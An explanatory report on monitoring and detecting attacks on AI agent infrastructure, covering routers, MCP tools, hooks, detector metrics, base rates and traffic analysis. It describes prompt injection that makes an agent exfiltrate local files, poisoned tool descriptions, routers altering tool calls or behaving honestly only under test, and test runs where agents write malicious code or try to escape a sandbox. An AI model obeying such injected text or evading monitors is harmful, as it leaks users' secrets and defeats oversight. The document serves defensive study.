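# Monitoring and detection of attacks on AI agent infrastructure

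## How AI agents use tools and where a monitor can watch

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can act, for example by running a shell command, editing a file or querying a database. The model only produces text, so when a task needs an action, it writes a tool call, a structured message containing a tool's name and arguments. The agent program, sometimes called a harness, reads the message, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

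Other software often sits between the model and the tool, and different companies may run different parts of it. An attacker who controls one link in this chain can change what the agent does or copy the data that passes through. Monitoring means recording events at one or more points on the chain and using those records to judge whether an attack is under way.

Many agents now reach their model through a router, which forwards the agent's requests to a model provider and relays the answers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that LiteLLM, the most popular open-source router, has over 240 million downloads from one public software store. That count includes repeat and automated downloads, so it doesn't measure how many people use the software. Most traffic between agents and tools follows the Model Context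 Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling external tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* calls it the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools.

### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent program combines that request with a list of available tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The program sends all of this to the address in its settings, which in this example belongs to a router.

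The connection's encryption ends at the router. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the router decrypts the request, checks the caller's credential, picks a provider account from a pool, attaches that account's key and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. Inside the router, the prompt, the tool definitions and any passwords in the conversation are in plain text. The request may also pass through more than one router, and the developer usually configures only the first and cannot see the rest of the route (Help Net Security, *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*).

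At the provider, the model processes the request and identifies a missing library as the cause of the test failure. Its response contains a sentence of explanation and a shell tool call with the command `npm install lodash`, which installs a common JavaScript package. In the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the call includes the tool's name and a unique identifier that later links the result to the call.

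The response travels back through the router. The agent program extracts the arguments, applies its permission rules, perhaps asks the developer for approval, and runs the command. npm then downloads the package from a public registry and adds it to the project. The package is third-party code, and the agent program's shell has the developer's permissions, so a malicious package can access whatever the developer can.

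Finally, the agent program sends the command's output to the model in a new request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that this request also contains the earlier messages and the model's previous answer. The router therefore receives the conversation so far on every round, including the contents of files the agent has read. The loop ends when the model returns something other than a tool call.

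In this example the shell belongs to the agent program, but other tools belong to MCP servers, which are separate programs. To get a bug report from the team's issue tracker, the agent program would first send the tracker's MCP server a `tools/list` request and receive the names, descriptions and schemas of its tools. Once the model had chosen a tool, the agent program would send a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, and the server would return the text of the bug report. According to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Walker, 2026), local servers exchange these messages through a direct channel between two processes on one machine, while remote servers use HTTP.

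The agent may also have loaded a skill, an instruction file that goes into the model's context. A team might write one to explain how it runs its tests. A skill needs no server and produces no call of its own.

### Where an attacker can stand

Anyone who operates a router, publishes a package, runs an MCP server, distributes a skill or writes text that the model reads has a position on this path, and the attacks open to them change different things. Fu and colleagues distinguish the response the provider produced, the response the router delivered and the action the agent program executed. In an honest system the three agree, and comparing them is a convenient way to tell the attacks apart.

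In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, a document or a tool's output, and the model itself produces a harmful call after reading them. The router delivers that call unchanged and the agent program executes it, so all three records match. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes a case known as ContextCrush, in which a coding agent fetched documentation from a poisoned library. The documentation contained hidden instructions to read local files and post their contents where the attacker could collect them.

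An attacker can tamper with a payload without influencing the model. For example, if the provider's response contains `npm install lodash`, a router can replace the package name with another, and the agent program installs the substitute. No single party on the client's side has both the original response and the altered one. The altered call can look normal, partly because it still fits the tool's schema. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that no provider enforces a cryptographic check between client and model that would expose the change, and that some routers do tamper with payloads in practice. An attacker can also alter a tool result on its way to the model.

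A compromised tool can cause harm through what it does, even when the agent calls it exactly as intended. *MalTool* (2026) gives three conditions for such an attack: users install the tool, the agent selects it for a task, and its code contains the malicious behaviour. The attacker does not have to exploit a software flaw, because the agent program runs tools as part of its normal operation. A malicious package with a familiar name poses the same problem.

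Tool poisoning is a variant that puts the attack in the tool's description. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) lists descriptions, usage examples and annotations among the places where attackers can embed instructions. The model receives these as text along with the tool list, so the effect resembles prompt injection, but the defender's remedy is to vet the tool. The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A single review may not be enough, because the specification also allows a server's list of tools to change over time, and some installations fetch the newest version of an MCP server each time the agent loads it. Skills are less exposed to later changes because they are usually static files that someone has to update by hand.

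An attacker can copy secrets without changing anything the agent sends or receives. A router can scan the conversation for passwords and keys, save them, and forward every message unchanged. A malicious tool can do the same with the arguments it receives. The produced response, the delivered response and the executed action all match, and the developer's test still gets fixed. Xie and colleagues trace both copying and tampering by routers to the same capability, access to plain text.

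### Six observation points

The table follows the path outward in. "Block before execution" means stopping a harmful tool call before it takes effect.

| Observation point | What it sees | What it misses | Can it block before execution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Which servers a machine contacts, when, and how much data moves | The content of encrypted messages; calls to MCP servers on the same machine | Only whole connections, by destination |
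| Host operating system | The processes, file accesses and connections that a tool call causes | The conversation behind them; work that a remote tool does elsewhere | Yes, for single actions such as starting a program, if the operator has set rules |
| Router or company gateway | Prompts, tool definitions, tool calls and returned results in plain text | What the agent program does with a call; whether another router has altered it | Yes, by withholding the response |
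| MCP connection | Descriptions, arguments and results of MCP tools | The agent program's built-in tools, such as its shell; what a server does internally | Yes, if the monitor relays the calls |
| Agent program | The response as delivered, every call it executes and every result | Whether the response matches the provider's original; what happens inside a tool | Yes, call by call |
| Model provider | The request as it arrives and the response as the model produced it | Changes after the response leaves; execution on the developer's machine | In part: it can withhold a response and control the tools it runs itself |

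Encryption hides the contents of an exchange from a network observer, but some details stay visible. Xie and colleagues list what remains visible in their own encrypted design: the lengths of the request and response, their timing, the rhythm at which the answer streams in, and the server's name and address. Much of this list applies to any network observer. In the example, the observer would see the machine contact npm's registry whether the package was the right one or a substitute.

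A company proxy that decrypts traffic can see more than one that doesn't, and recent changes to MCP let it act on some details of a request without reading the message body. Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* shows a request that carries the method and the tool's name in its HTTP headers, the short labelled fields ahead of the body. Servers can also mark arguments to be copied into headers. The specification advises developers not to mark passwords or keys this way, because intermediaries can read the headers.

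The same revision removed protocol-level sessions and their session identifier, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A monitor that used the identifier to group calls into one piece of work now needs another way to do so.

Unlike the message-based points, the operating system records what ran, even if the messages were inaccurate. It would show npm starting, writing files and opening connections. But developers routinely install packages, and the record would not include the model's reason for installing this one.

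The agent program is the best place to observe the decision to call a tool. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an operator can attach hooks, which are small checks that run at fixed points in a session. A hook that runs before a tool call receives the tool's name and arguments. According to Anthropic's reference documentation, tools from MCP servers appear in the same form as built-in ones, so one check can cover both the shell and the issue tracker. However, the check examines the response that the router delivered and cannot compare it with the original.

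The provider has the model's original tool call but can't observe its execution when the tool runs on the developer's machine. For those tools, the developer sends the provider only the schema and the returned result, never the code. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, where it can observe the execution too.

Skills are hard to monitor at any of these points. Help Net Security's account of a whitepaper by Noma Security, a security vendor, contrasts them with MCP tools, whose parameters and responses a defender can log. A monitor can record that a skill entered the model's context and that the agent later deleted a file, but connecting the deletion to a particular line of the skill is guesswork because the model's processing comes between them.

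A monitoring point can also usually see more than it stores. Telemetry, the records that a system keeps of its own activity, often omits fields that an investigator would want. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, lists five types of event that Claude Code can export, covering model requests, tool results, approval decisions, user prompts and errors. The export is off until someone enables it, and even then it removes prompts and tool arguments by default. Anthropic documents a similar default for Cowork, another of its agent products. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a shared standard, also makes recording message content optional. There are good privacy reasons to leave this content out, because prompts and arguments can contain personal data and keys. However, a default record may then show that a shell call succeeded and lasted four seconds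 but omit the name of the package.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, makes the stronger claim that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack localised at another. The qualifier "localised" matters because some attacks leave traces at other layers. If a router substitutes a package, traces appear on the host as soon as the agent program acts on it, so a host monitor has some chance of detecting the attack. A router that only copies a key may leave no trace at any point the developer controls.

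### Detecting an attack and preventing one

A detector raises an alarm, while a preventive control stops the action. A preventive control therefore has to intercept the tool call and decide before the tool runs. Claude Code has hooks for both purposes. One kind runs after the model has written the arguments and before Claude Code processes the call, and can block or modify it. The other runs after the tool has finished, which suits an audit log but is too late to stop an action such as installing an npm package.

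Anthropic's example of a blocking hook is a script that reads each shell command and denies those containing `rm -rf`, which deletes files without asking for confirmation. The denial holds even when the user has turned off permission prompts, according to Blake Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained*. If a hook finds nothing wrong, the call must still pass the normal permission rules. If a hook depends on an MCP server that is unavailable, the agent program proceeds with the call. A rule against `rm -rf` also does not catch an install command with the wrong package name. The operator would need a list of acceptable packages to catch that.

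A person can act as the preventive control. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that the client show the arguments before sending them to the server. Its 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) also recommended logging tool use for audit. A client can conform to the specification without following these recommendations. Fu and colleagues write that most users run coding agents in the mode that approves actions automatically, because confirming each step takes up the time that the agent was meant to save.

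Checking the response cannot undo the theft of a secret in the request, because a malicious router may already have copied it. Preventing the theft requires keeping the secret out of the conversation or ensuring that the router cannot read it in plain text. Defenders usually detect the theft later, when somebody uses the stolen key. To make such use easy to recognize, they can plant a canary credential, a key with no legitimate use, so that any use of it reveals a theft.

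### Measuring a detector

Several measures recur in the evidence on detectors. Recall is the share of attacks that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that the detector flags. The base rate is the share of all events that are attacks. The example below uses invented counts for a detector that examines 100,000 tool calls.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
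| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless calls | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The detector has good recall, at 90% (90 out of 100), and a low false-positive rate, at 1% (999 out of 99,900). But because the base rate is 0.1% (100 out of 100,000), only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, point to an attack. An analyst will find roughly eleven false alarms for each real one.

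The base rate causes this. If the same detector faced 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless calls, it would flag 900 of the attacks and 10 of the harmless calls, so almost 99% of its alarms would be correct. Researchers often build test sets with a large share of attacks because experiments with rare events are slow and expensive. At a company where attacks are rare, a smaller share of alarms will be correct than in such a test, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

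Most detectors give each event a score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless calls. AUROC, the fourth measure, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless event, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing detectors across test sets. However, two detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely in recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, and an operator with thousands of harmless calls a day needs to know that recall.

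## What theory says a monitor can and cannot detect

A monitor can miss an attack because its detector is poor, or because the records it reads look the same with and without the attack. Better software can help only in the first case. Some results from statistics and computer science show when the second case applies. Each result depends on assumptions that a defender can sometimes change.

### The limit set by the evidence

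Suppose a monitor receives evidence about each event, such as the text of a tool call, and either raises an alarm or does not. The evidence follows the probability distribution P₀ when there is no attack and P₁ when there is one. The total variation distance, TV(P₀, P₁), is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of observations. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same observation.

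Let A be the set of observations that trigger an alarm. Recall is then P₁(A), the probability of an alarm during an attack, and the false-positive rate is P₀(A). Therefore:

recall − false-positive rate = P₁(A) − P₀(A) ≤ TV(P₀, P₁)

The inequality holds because the total variation distance is the largest such gap over all sets, and A is one of those sets. A detector that decides partly at random is an average of detectors with fixed alarm sets, so the same limit applies to it. The limit holds regardless of the detector's size or training. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies this standard result to monitors of AI agents. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) reports that Sadasivan and colleagues applied it to detectors of AI-written text in 2023.

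Suppose the only information a monitor gets about an install command is whether the package is on a company's approved list, is well known but not approved, or is unknown.

| What the monitor sees | Share of honest calls | Share of tampered calls |
|---|---|---|
| Approved package | 90% | 50% |
| Well-known package, not approved | 9% | 30% |
| Unknown package | 1% | 20% |

The total variation distance is 0.4. A detector that flags every unapproved package reaches the limit, with 50% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. An operator who can tolerate only 1% false positives must flag only the unknown packages, which gives 20% recall, although the inequality would allow 41%. The bound can therefore be well above the achievable recall at the low false-positive rates that operators need.

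A router can replace the package name in an install command. Xie and colleagues point out that the agent cannot tell from outside that the command is a substitute, because the text would be identical if the model had written it. Without the original, the client can judge only by whether such a command is more common among tampered calls than among honest ones. If each possible command is equally common in both groups, the total variation distance between the two distributions is zero, and every detector flags the same share of honest and tampered calls.

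Real tampering often won't meet that condition, because the attacker wants the command to do something useful, such as fetch a package they control. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) distinguishes the claim that a single record cannot prove misconduct, since some honest system could have produced it, from the claim that honest and dishonest systems produce the same records equally often. A strange package name can be good evidence of tampering even though it isn't proof.

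The bound applies only to the evidence the monitor receives, so a defender can also improve detection by supplying more. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors to separate normal sessions from attacked ones. With only tool names, response lengths and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments, AUROC levelled off at about 0.64. With the text of the arguments and responses, it rose to about 0.89 for the same type of model. A provider's signature on the model's output would be stronger evidence, since the client could check a call against what the model produced.

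Xu measured the value of extra evidence for a related task, detecting whether an assistant serving one customer has revealed another customer's data. Nine language models acted as monitors on synthetic cases, which let Xu set the total variation distance exactly. Xu scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless cases let through, where chance is 50%. When the distance was 0, the models scored at chance, the best any monitor could do. When it was 1, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9%. Telling the models what to check closed 61% of that gap, so poor use of the available evidence caused much of the shortfall.

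When a single record held no usable evidence, the models needed a second run of the same request with the other customer's data changed. They still scored 50.4% when asked to imagine that run. An actual second run, with a rule for comparing the two answers, raised the score to 90.0%. A developer could try something similar with a router by sending the same request directly to the provider. However, a language model can word its answer differently each time, so a rule that treats every difference as an attack will produce many false alarms. In Xu's tests, a broad comparison flagged 75.7% of harmless cases. Comparing only the requested field flagged 0.9% of them but caught just 1.4% of the leaks that appeared elsewhere in the answer. For an install command, the developer would face a similar choice between comparing package names and comparing whole commands.

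### Rare attacks and false alarms

When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer network that writes a million log records a day. It assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, and treats every ten records as one event, so two events in 100,000 are hostile. For two-thirds of the alarms to be correct, a detector that catches every intrusion must have a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms are correct.

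Recall matters much less in this calculation. At the stricter false-positive rate, reducing recall from 100% to 70% lowers the share of alarms that are correct from two-thirds to about 58%. Axelsson concluded that what such a system can achieve is limited more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognises intrusions.

The same arithmetic applies to tool calls. Suppose a router has altered 10 out of 100,000 calls, and a screen checks all 100,000 with 89% recall and a 6.7% false-positive rate. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) gives these rates for a synthetic test by Liu and colleagues.

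- True alarms: 10 × 0.89 = 8.9
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.067 ≈ 6,700

About one alarm in 750 is for an altered call. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000. Axelsson doubted that people would respond properly even then. He found no experiments on security staff, but studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested to him that most operators lose trust in a device once half of its alarms are false.

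The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate, and Axelsson acknowledged that his own was a guess. *StepShield* (2026) used 8.1%, the share of rogue cases in its test set. At that rate, about 60% of the alarms from a language-model monitor with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate would be correct. With 10 attacks in 100,000 events, only about 1 in 590 of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. A company that doesn't know how often its agents are attacked can't tell which figure is closer to its own.

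The calculation also treats the false-positive rate as fixed, although that rate depends on what the harmless events look like. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. At a 2% attack rate, only 7.6% of its alarms were correct. Changing the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks moved this figure between 3.9% and 11.7%, with the detector and the attack rate unchanged.

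An operator can improve these odds by grouping calls or requiring a second signal. Suppose the 100,000 calls form 1,000 sessions of 100 calls each, and the 10 altered calls fall in different sessions. Suppose also that a second detector has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and that its errors are independent of the screen's. The table gives the expected number of alarms.

| Rule for raising an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
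|---|---|---|---|
| The screen flags a call | 8.9 | 6,699 | 0.13% |
| The screen flags a whole session | 8.9 | 66 | 12% |
| Both detectors flag the same call | 7.1 | 67 | 10% |
| Both detectors flag the same session | 7.1 | 0.7 | 91% |

The gain from grouping depends on having a detector that judges a whole session with the same recall and false-positive rate as before. Raising an alarm whenever the screen flags any call would not achieve this, because 99.9% of harmless 100-call sessions would contain at least one false flag if false flags occur independently. Counting the flags works better, but only when an attack affects many calls. A harmless session would average 6.7 flags, a session with one altered call about 7.5, and a session with ten altered calls about 15.

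Independence is just as hard to achieve. Two detectors that read the same text will often flag the same odd but harmless command, and if the second repeats every false alarm of the first, requiring both removes none of them. Signals from different kinds of evidence are more likely to be independent. An operator might combine a screen of tool calls with the host's record of network connections, or with traps that a compromised agent triggers, as in *AgentShield* (2026). Requiring two signals also lets more attacks through, nearly two more in the table.

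*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alarms, as an alternative to acting on every alarm, which is expensive, or ignoring them all, which makes the detector pointless.

### Copying that leaves no trace

A monitor that sees only the client's traffic cannot detect a router that copies a password and forwards every message unchanged. The traffic has the same distribution without the attack (P₀) as with it (P₁), so the total variation distance is zero and recall equals the false-positive rate. A more capable model reading the same messages would do no better. A signature on the provider's response doesn't help either, because the router copies the password from the request.

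The argument depends on the assumption that copying does not affect the traffic. In principle, a router might answer more slowly while it searches for passwords. But response times also vary for harmless reasons, and a router can search after delivering the answer, so a defender should not count on seeing a delay.

Evidence of the theft has to come from outside the traffic. A canary credential, or planted key, can provide it, but only if someone later uses the key somewhere the defender can observe. A thief who wants source code may read the code and never use the key. If a request passed through several routers, use of the key proves that somebody took it but may not show which router did.

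Even without detecting anything, a defender can also make what a router might copy less useful to a thief, for example by using keys that expire after an hour or give access to only one project.

### What a clean test can establish

Before trusting a router, a company might send it test requests and check whether the answers come back unaltered. Suppose the router tampers with each request independently with probability p. The chance that all n tests come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest tampering rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

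(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The 95% upper bound on the tampering rate is about 3% after 100 clean tests and about 1% after 300. Ruling out a rate of 10 in 100,000, as in the base-rate example, takes about 30,000 clean tests.

The same reasoning applies to tests of a monitor. In one of Xu's experiments, every model scored perfectly on 80 trials of each kind. Xu reported a lower bound of 95.5% on accuracy, so the error rate could be as high as 4.5%. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3.75%. Xu's figure matches a stricter two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side instead of 5% on one.

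The false-alarm test for *AgentShield* consisted of 485 runs without attacks, five for each of 97 tasks. If all 485 runs had been independent and free of alarms, the upper bound on the false-positive rate would be about 0.6%. But if a task that causes no alarm once is likely to cause none the next time, the runs are not independent, and they provide less information about new tasks than runs of 485 different tasks would.

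For a router, the weakest premise is that it treats tests like ordinary traffic. The rule bounds the tampering rate only for requests like those in the test. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that Liu and colleagues found that some malicious routers behaved honestly until particular conditions held, and warned that their tests might not have met other such conditions. A router's operator can also change its software after the test.

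A company can address both problems by choosing a random sample of its real calls to check after the responses have arrived. The router then has no separate test traffic to recognise. If 10 of 100,000 daily calls are altered, a random check of 1,000 calls has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. Over 30 days of daily checks at the same rate of tampering, the chance rises to about 95%. The company also needs a trustworthy record of what the model produced, because a checker without the original may not notice that a call was altered.

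### Malicious programs and unusual behaviour

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, showed that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it is a virus, meaning a program that infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly modified. This limit applies to a defender who might prefer to inspect a tool's code before installing it.

His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a procedure D can examine any program and always decide correctly whether it is a virus. Someone can then write a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D classifies it as harmless. If D classifies the program as a virus, the program infects nothing, so D is wrong. If D classifies it as harmless, the program spreads, so D is wrong in both cases and cannot exist. The proof still works if "infects other programs" becomes "sends the user's files to a stranger", so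 it also covers malicious agent tools.

Watching what a program does, instead of reading its code, does not in general avoid the problem of judging the program by its appearance. Cohen observed that viruses use the same system services as legitimate programs. By his definition, even a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus, although few people would want to block one. Whether such a program does harm depends on its input, so an observer would have to recognise harmful inputs in advance, which raises the same problem. Cohen (1987) later concluded in *Computer Viruses* that defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems.

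The proof is a weaker obstacle in practice than it may sound. It rules out a procedure that is right about every possible program, but not one that is right about nearly all the tools a company will ever install. Cohen noted that a suitable check can detect any particular virus, and that a defender might accept some false alarms and misses to catch many viruses. Evans (2017) similarly argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the theory is a reason to redefine the problem and look for solutions that work well in practice. Only testing can show how often a scanner will be wrong, because the proof gives no estimate.

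Cohen suggested one way to live with errors: report events that are rare in normal use. This is a form of anomaly detection, and it can flag attacks that nobody has seen before. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson criticised the approach in an influential 2010 paper on network intrusion detection, arguing that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding meaningful exceptions. A system trained on normal traffic can report that something is new, but an operator needs to know whether it is hostile.

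Coding agents show the difficulty. A developer who starts a project in a new programming language will install unfamiliar packages, run new commands and perhaps connect another MCP server, all of which is unusual but harmless. Meanwhile, a malicious package can arrive through an ordinary install command.

Test data can hide this weakness if the harmless activity in it is too uniform. A large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested intrusion detectors that looked for known attack patterns. When the testers introduced new attacks, detection rates fell sharply but false alarms did not rise. Axelsson conjectured that this was because the harmless traffic had stayed the same, but export restrictions kept him from examining the data.

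Sommer and Paxson accepted some uses of anomaly detection, but advised researchers to keep its scope narrow and to understand the system they were monitoring. For example, an agent that only looks up orders in one database has a fairly stable routine, so a sudden shell command would be a useful warning, whereas the same command from a coding agent would mean very little.

### Working within the limits

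Staff can't investigate thousands of alarms a day, so an operator can start from the number of cases they have time to review. A team that can examine 20 of 100,000 calls should rank the calls by how suspicious they look and read the top 20. Because almost all calls are harmless, the false-positive rate is at most about 0.02%.

Current detectors of prompt injection vary widely in how many attacks they catch at low false-positive rates. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), the tested detectors caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the paper concludes that none was fit to block attacks automatically at a low false-positive rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports better results. Four of its detectors kept false positives near zero on two simulated agent benchmarks and caught more than half of the injections on each, although they missed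 most of those unrelated to the agent's task. The paper calls its detection rates upper bounds, because an attacker who knew the detector would lower them. It advises developers to measure false positives on their own agent's tool outputs, since the rate on ordinary prose does not predict them.

Some controls don't require deciding whether a call is malicious. For example, a program can always determine whether a package name is on an approved list, so an agent program can refuse all other packages. The list needs upkeep, and the rule will block some legitimate work. The rule also provides no protection if an attacker compromises an approved package.

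Limits on a tool's permissions can contain some of that damage. If the operating system denies a tool access to the network, the tool cannot send stolen files over it, whatever its code was written to do. But many tools need a connection to work, such as one that reads bug reports from a remote tracker. An operator who allows that connection must still judge what the tool sends through it.

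## Studies of network and host monitoring

An operator who lets an agent's tools use the internet can monitor the traffic at a network device or record activity on the machine that runs the tools. A network monitor covers every machine whose traffic passes through it and keeps working if an attacker takes over one of them, but an attacker who controls a machine's operating system can interfere with a host monitor on that machine.

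### Destinations

Agents usually connect over TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, which leaves destinations, timing and volume visible. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company machines, the way a program opens a TLS connection can also identify the software library it uses. This may distinguish a script from a browser when both contact the same model provider.

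The destinations of an agent's network traffic roughly show where its work happens. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded agents' traffic alongside their session logs. Claude Code sends web searches to the model provider, so a search appears on the network mostly as traffic to that provider. When it fetches a particular page, the developer's own machine looks up the site's address and downloads the page.

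The simplest detector built on this evidence checks traffic against a list of approved destinations. It would catch a malicious package that sends stolen files to a server that isn't on the list. It is much weaker against traffic to an approved server, because an attacker can have an account there too.

Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes malware that received commands and returned results through OpenAI's Assistants API, a legitimate service for building AI assistants. In July 2025 the company's incident response team investigated an intrusion in which the attackers had been inside an organisation's systems for several months. The team found the malware by examining programs on the affected machines. A network allowlist that included OpenAI would have let the malware's traffic through. OpenAI disabled an account that the attackers had probably used. A review found that the account had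 made only limited API calls and had not used any models, so checking model outputs for misuse would have found nothing.

The incident shows that a trusted destination is poor evidence of safe traffic, though one case can't establish how common this is. Microsoft published a query that other defenders can use to count connections to OpenAI's API by program, along with the number of machines and days involved. The program's name comes from the host. A coding agent that contacts OpenAI from 300 machines is probably routine, while a system utility that does so from one machine is worth investigating. A legitimate program's name doesn't prove that the traffic is safe, because malware can run inside that program.

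The destination of a request also identifies the provider but not the customer. A company could allow only requests that carry its own API key, but it would have to decrypt the traffic to see the key.

### Decrypting traffic at a company gateway

To decrypt traffic, a company installs its own root certificate on employees' machines so that the machines trust certificates the company issues. Its gateway can then present itself as the model provider and sit between two encrypted connections, as a router does, though the employer imposes the gateway rather than leaving the choice to the developer.

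With this access, the gateway can block a request that uses an outsider's key or withhold a response that contains a forbidden command. It can also supply text to detectors that read tool arguments and results.

Logging full requests at a gateway poses a high privacy risk because an agent resends the conversation so far on every round. The logs will contain many copies of the same source code, customer records and private remarks. The company can reduce the risk by logging only the fields it needs, such as tool names and a short identifier for each key, but the gateway still handles everything in plain text.

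Decryption also creates new targets for an attacker. Someone who takes over the gateway can copy secrets and alter tool calls, as a malicious router can. Someone who steals the private key behind the root certificate can impersonate almost any website to the company's machines. The agent program no longer receives the provider's certificate, so it relies on the gateway to check that the provider's server is genuine. Some programs refuse the substitute certificate, and each exemption the operator makes for them leaves a gap in the monitoring.

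### What sizes and timing reveal

A company that does not decrypt the traffic can try to infer activity from the size and timing of packets. A message encrypted with TLS is as long as the original plus a small constant. Models usually stream their answers in small pieces, often one word or part of a word at a time, so the sequence of packet sizes reflects the lengths of the words.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise the topic of a question to a language model from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets in the answer. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from a public question-and-answer site. They then trained classifiers on the packet data, holding out 20 versions of the money laundering question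 for testing.

The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision (the share of alarms that are correct) across all levels of recall. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The weakest result was 71%, for one of Amazon's models. The results are strong, but they cover a single topic under controlled conditions.

The paper also projects 100% precision at 5% to 20% recall for 17 models if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. The test data do not support a projection this strong. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had been in the test set and none had caused a false alarm, the 3/n rule would allow a false-positive rate of up to about 0.026%. That rate would produce about 2.6 false alarms in 10,000 unrelated conversations. At 20% recall, the one relevant conversation would produce 0.2 true alarms on average,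 so precision could be as low as 7%. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection conservatively.

Adding random padding, sending several tokens at once and injecting fake packets each lowered the attack's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding to their streamed answers.

Later work extends the inference from topics to models and tasks. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified which of ten models had produced an answer, with a balanced accuracy (the average recall across the ten models) of 97.7%. They also identified which of six categories a prompt belonged to, with 76.7% accuracy, and which of ten tasks a team of agents was performing, with up to 90.7% accuracy. They ran the models on their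 own server, and the classifier always chose from a known list of options. An observer on a real network would also encounter models and tasks that aren't on the list, and would have to work out where each interaction began and ended.

An eavesdropper can use the same techniques to profile people. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes a classifier that recognises which agent someone is using. The eavesdropper can then combine a person's agent use over time with known links between agents and types of user to guess that person's private attributes. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.866 for this classifier.

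It is harder for a defender to tell whether an agent is doing something malicious. Li and colleagues tested 13 existing traffic-analysis methods on 209 agent runs, 20 of them malicious. Seven of the methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. All 13 classified more than 90% of the runs correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would have classified 90.4% correctly.

The results depended heavily on the type of misuse. Four methods caught nearly all the attacks on a web application, which generate distinctive traffic, but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox. Those runs looked like ordinary programming to a network observer. Four other methods did relatively well on all three types. Across the whole test, Deep Fingerprinting caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs and wrongly flagged 2 of the 189 harmless ones. At those rates, if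 one run in 1,000 were malicious, about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

Two features of the test make its results harder to generalize. The researchers hid the destination addresses from the classifiers, so a company that included the addresses might get better results. On the other hand, in all the malicious runs, agents were carrying out harmful requests. None involved a tampered payload or a compromised tool, which might be harder to detect because most of the session may be ordinary work.

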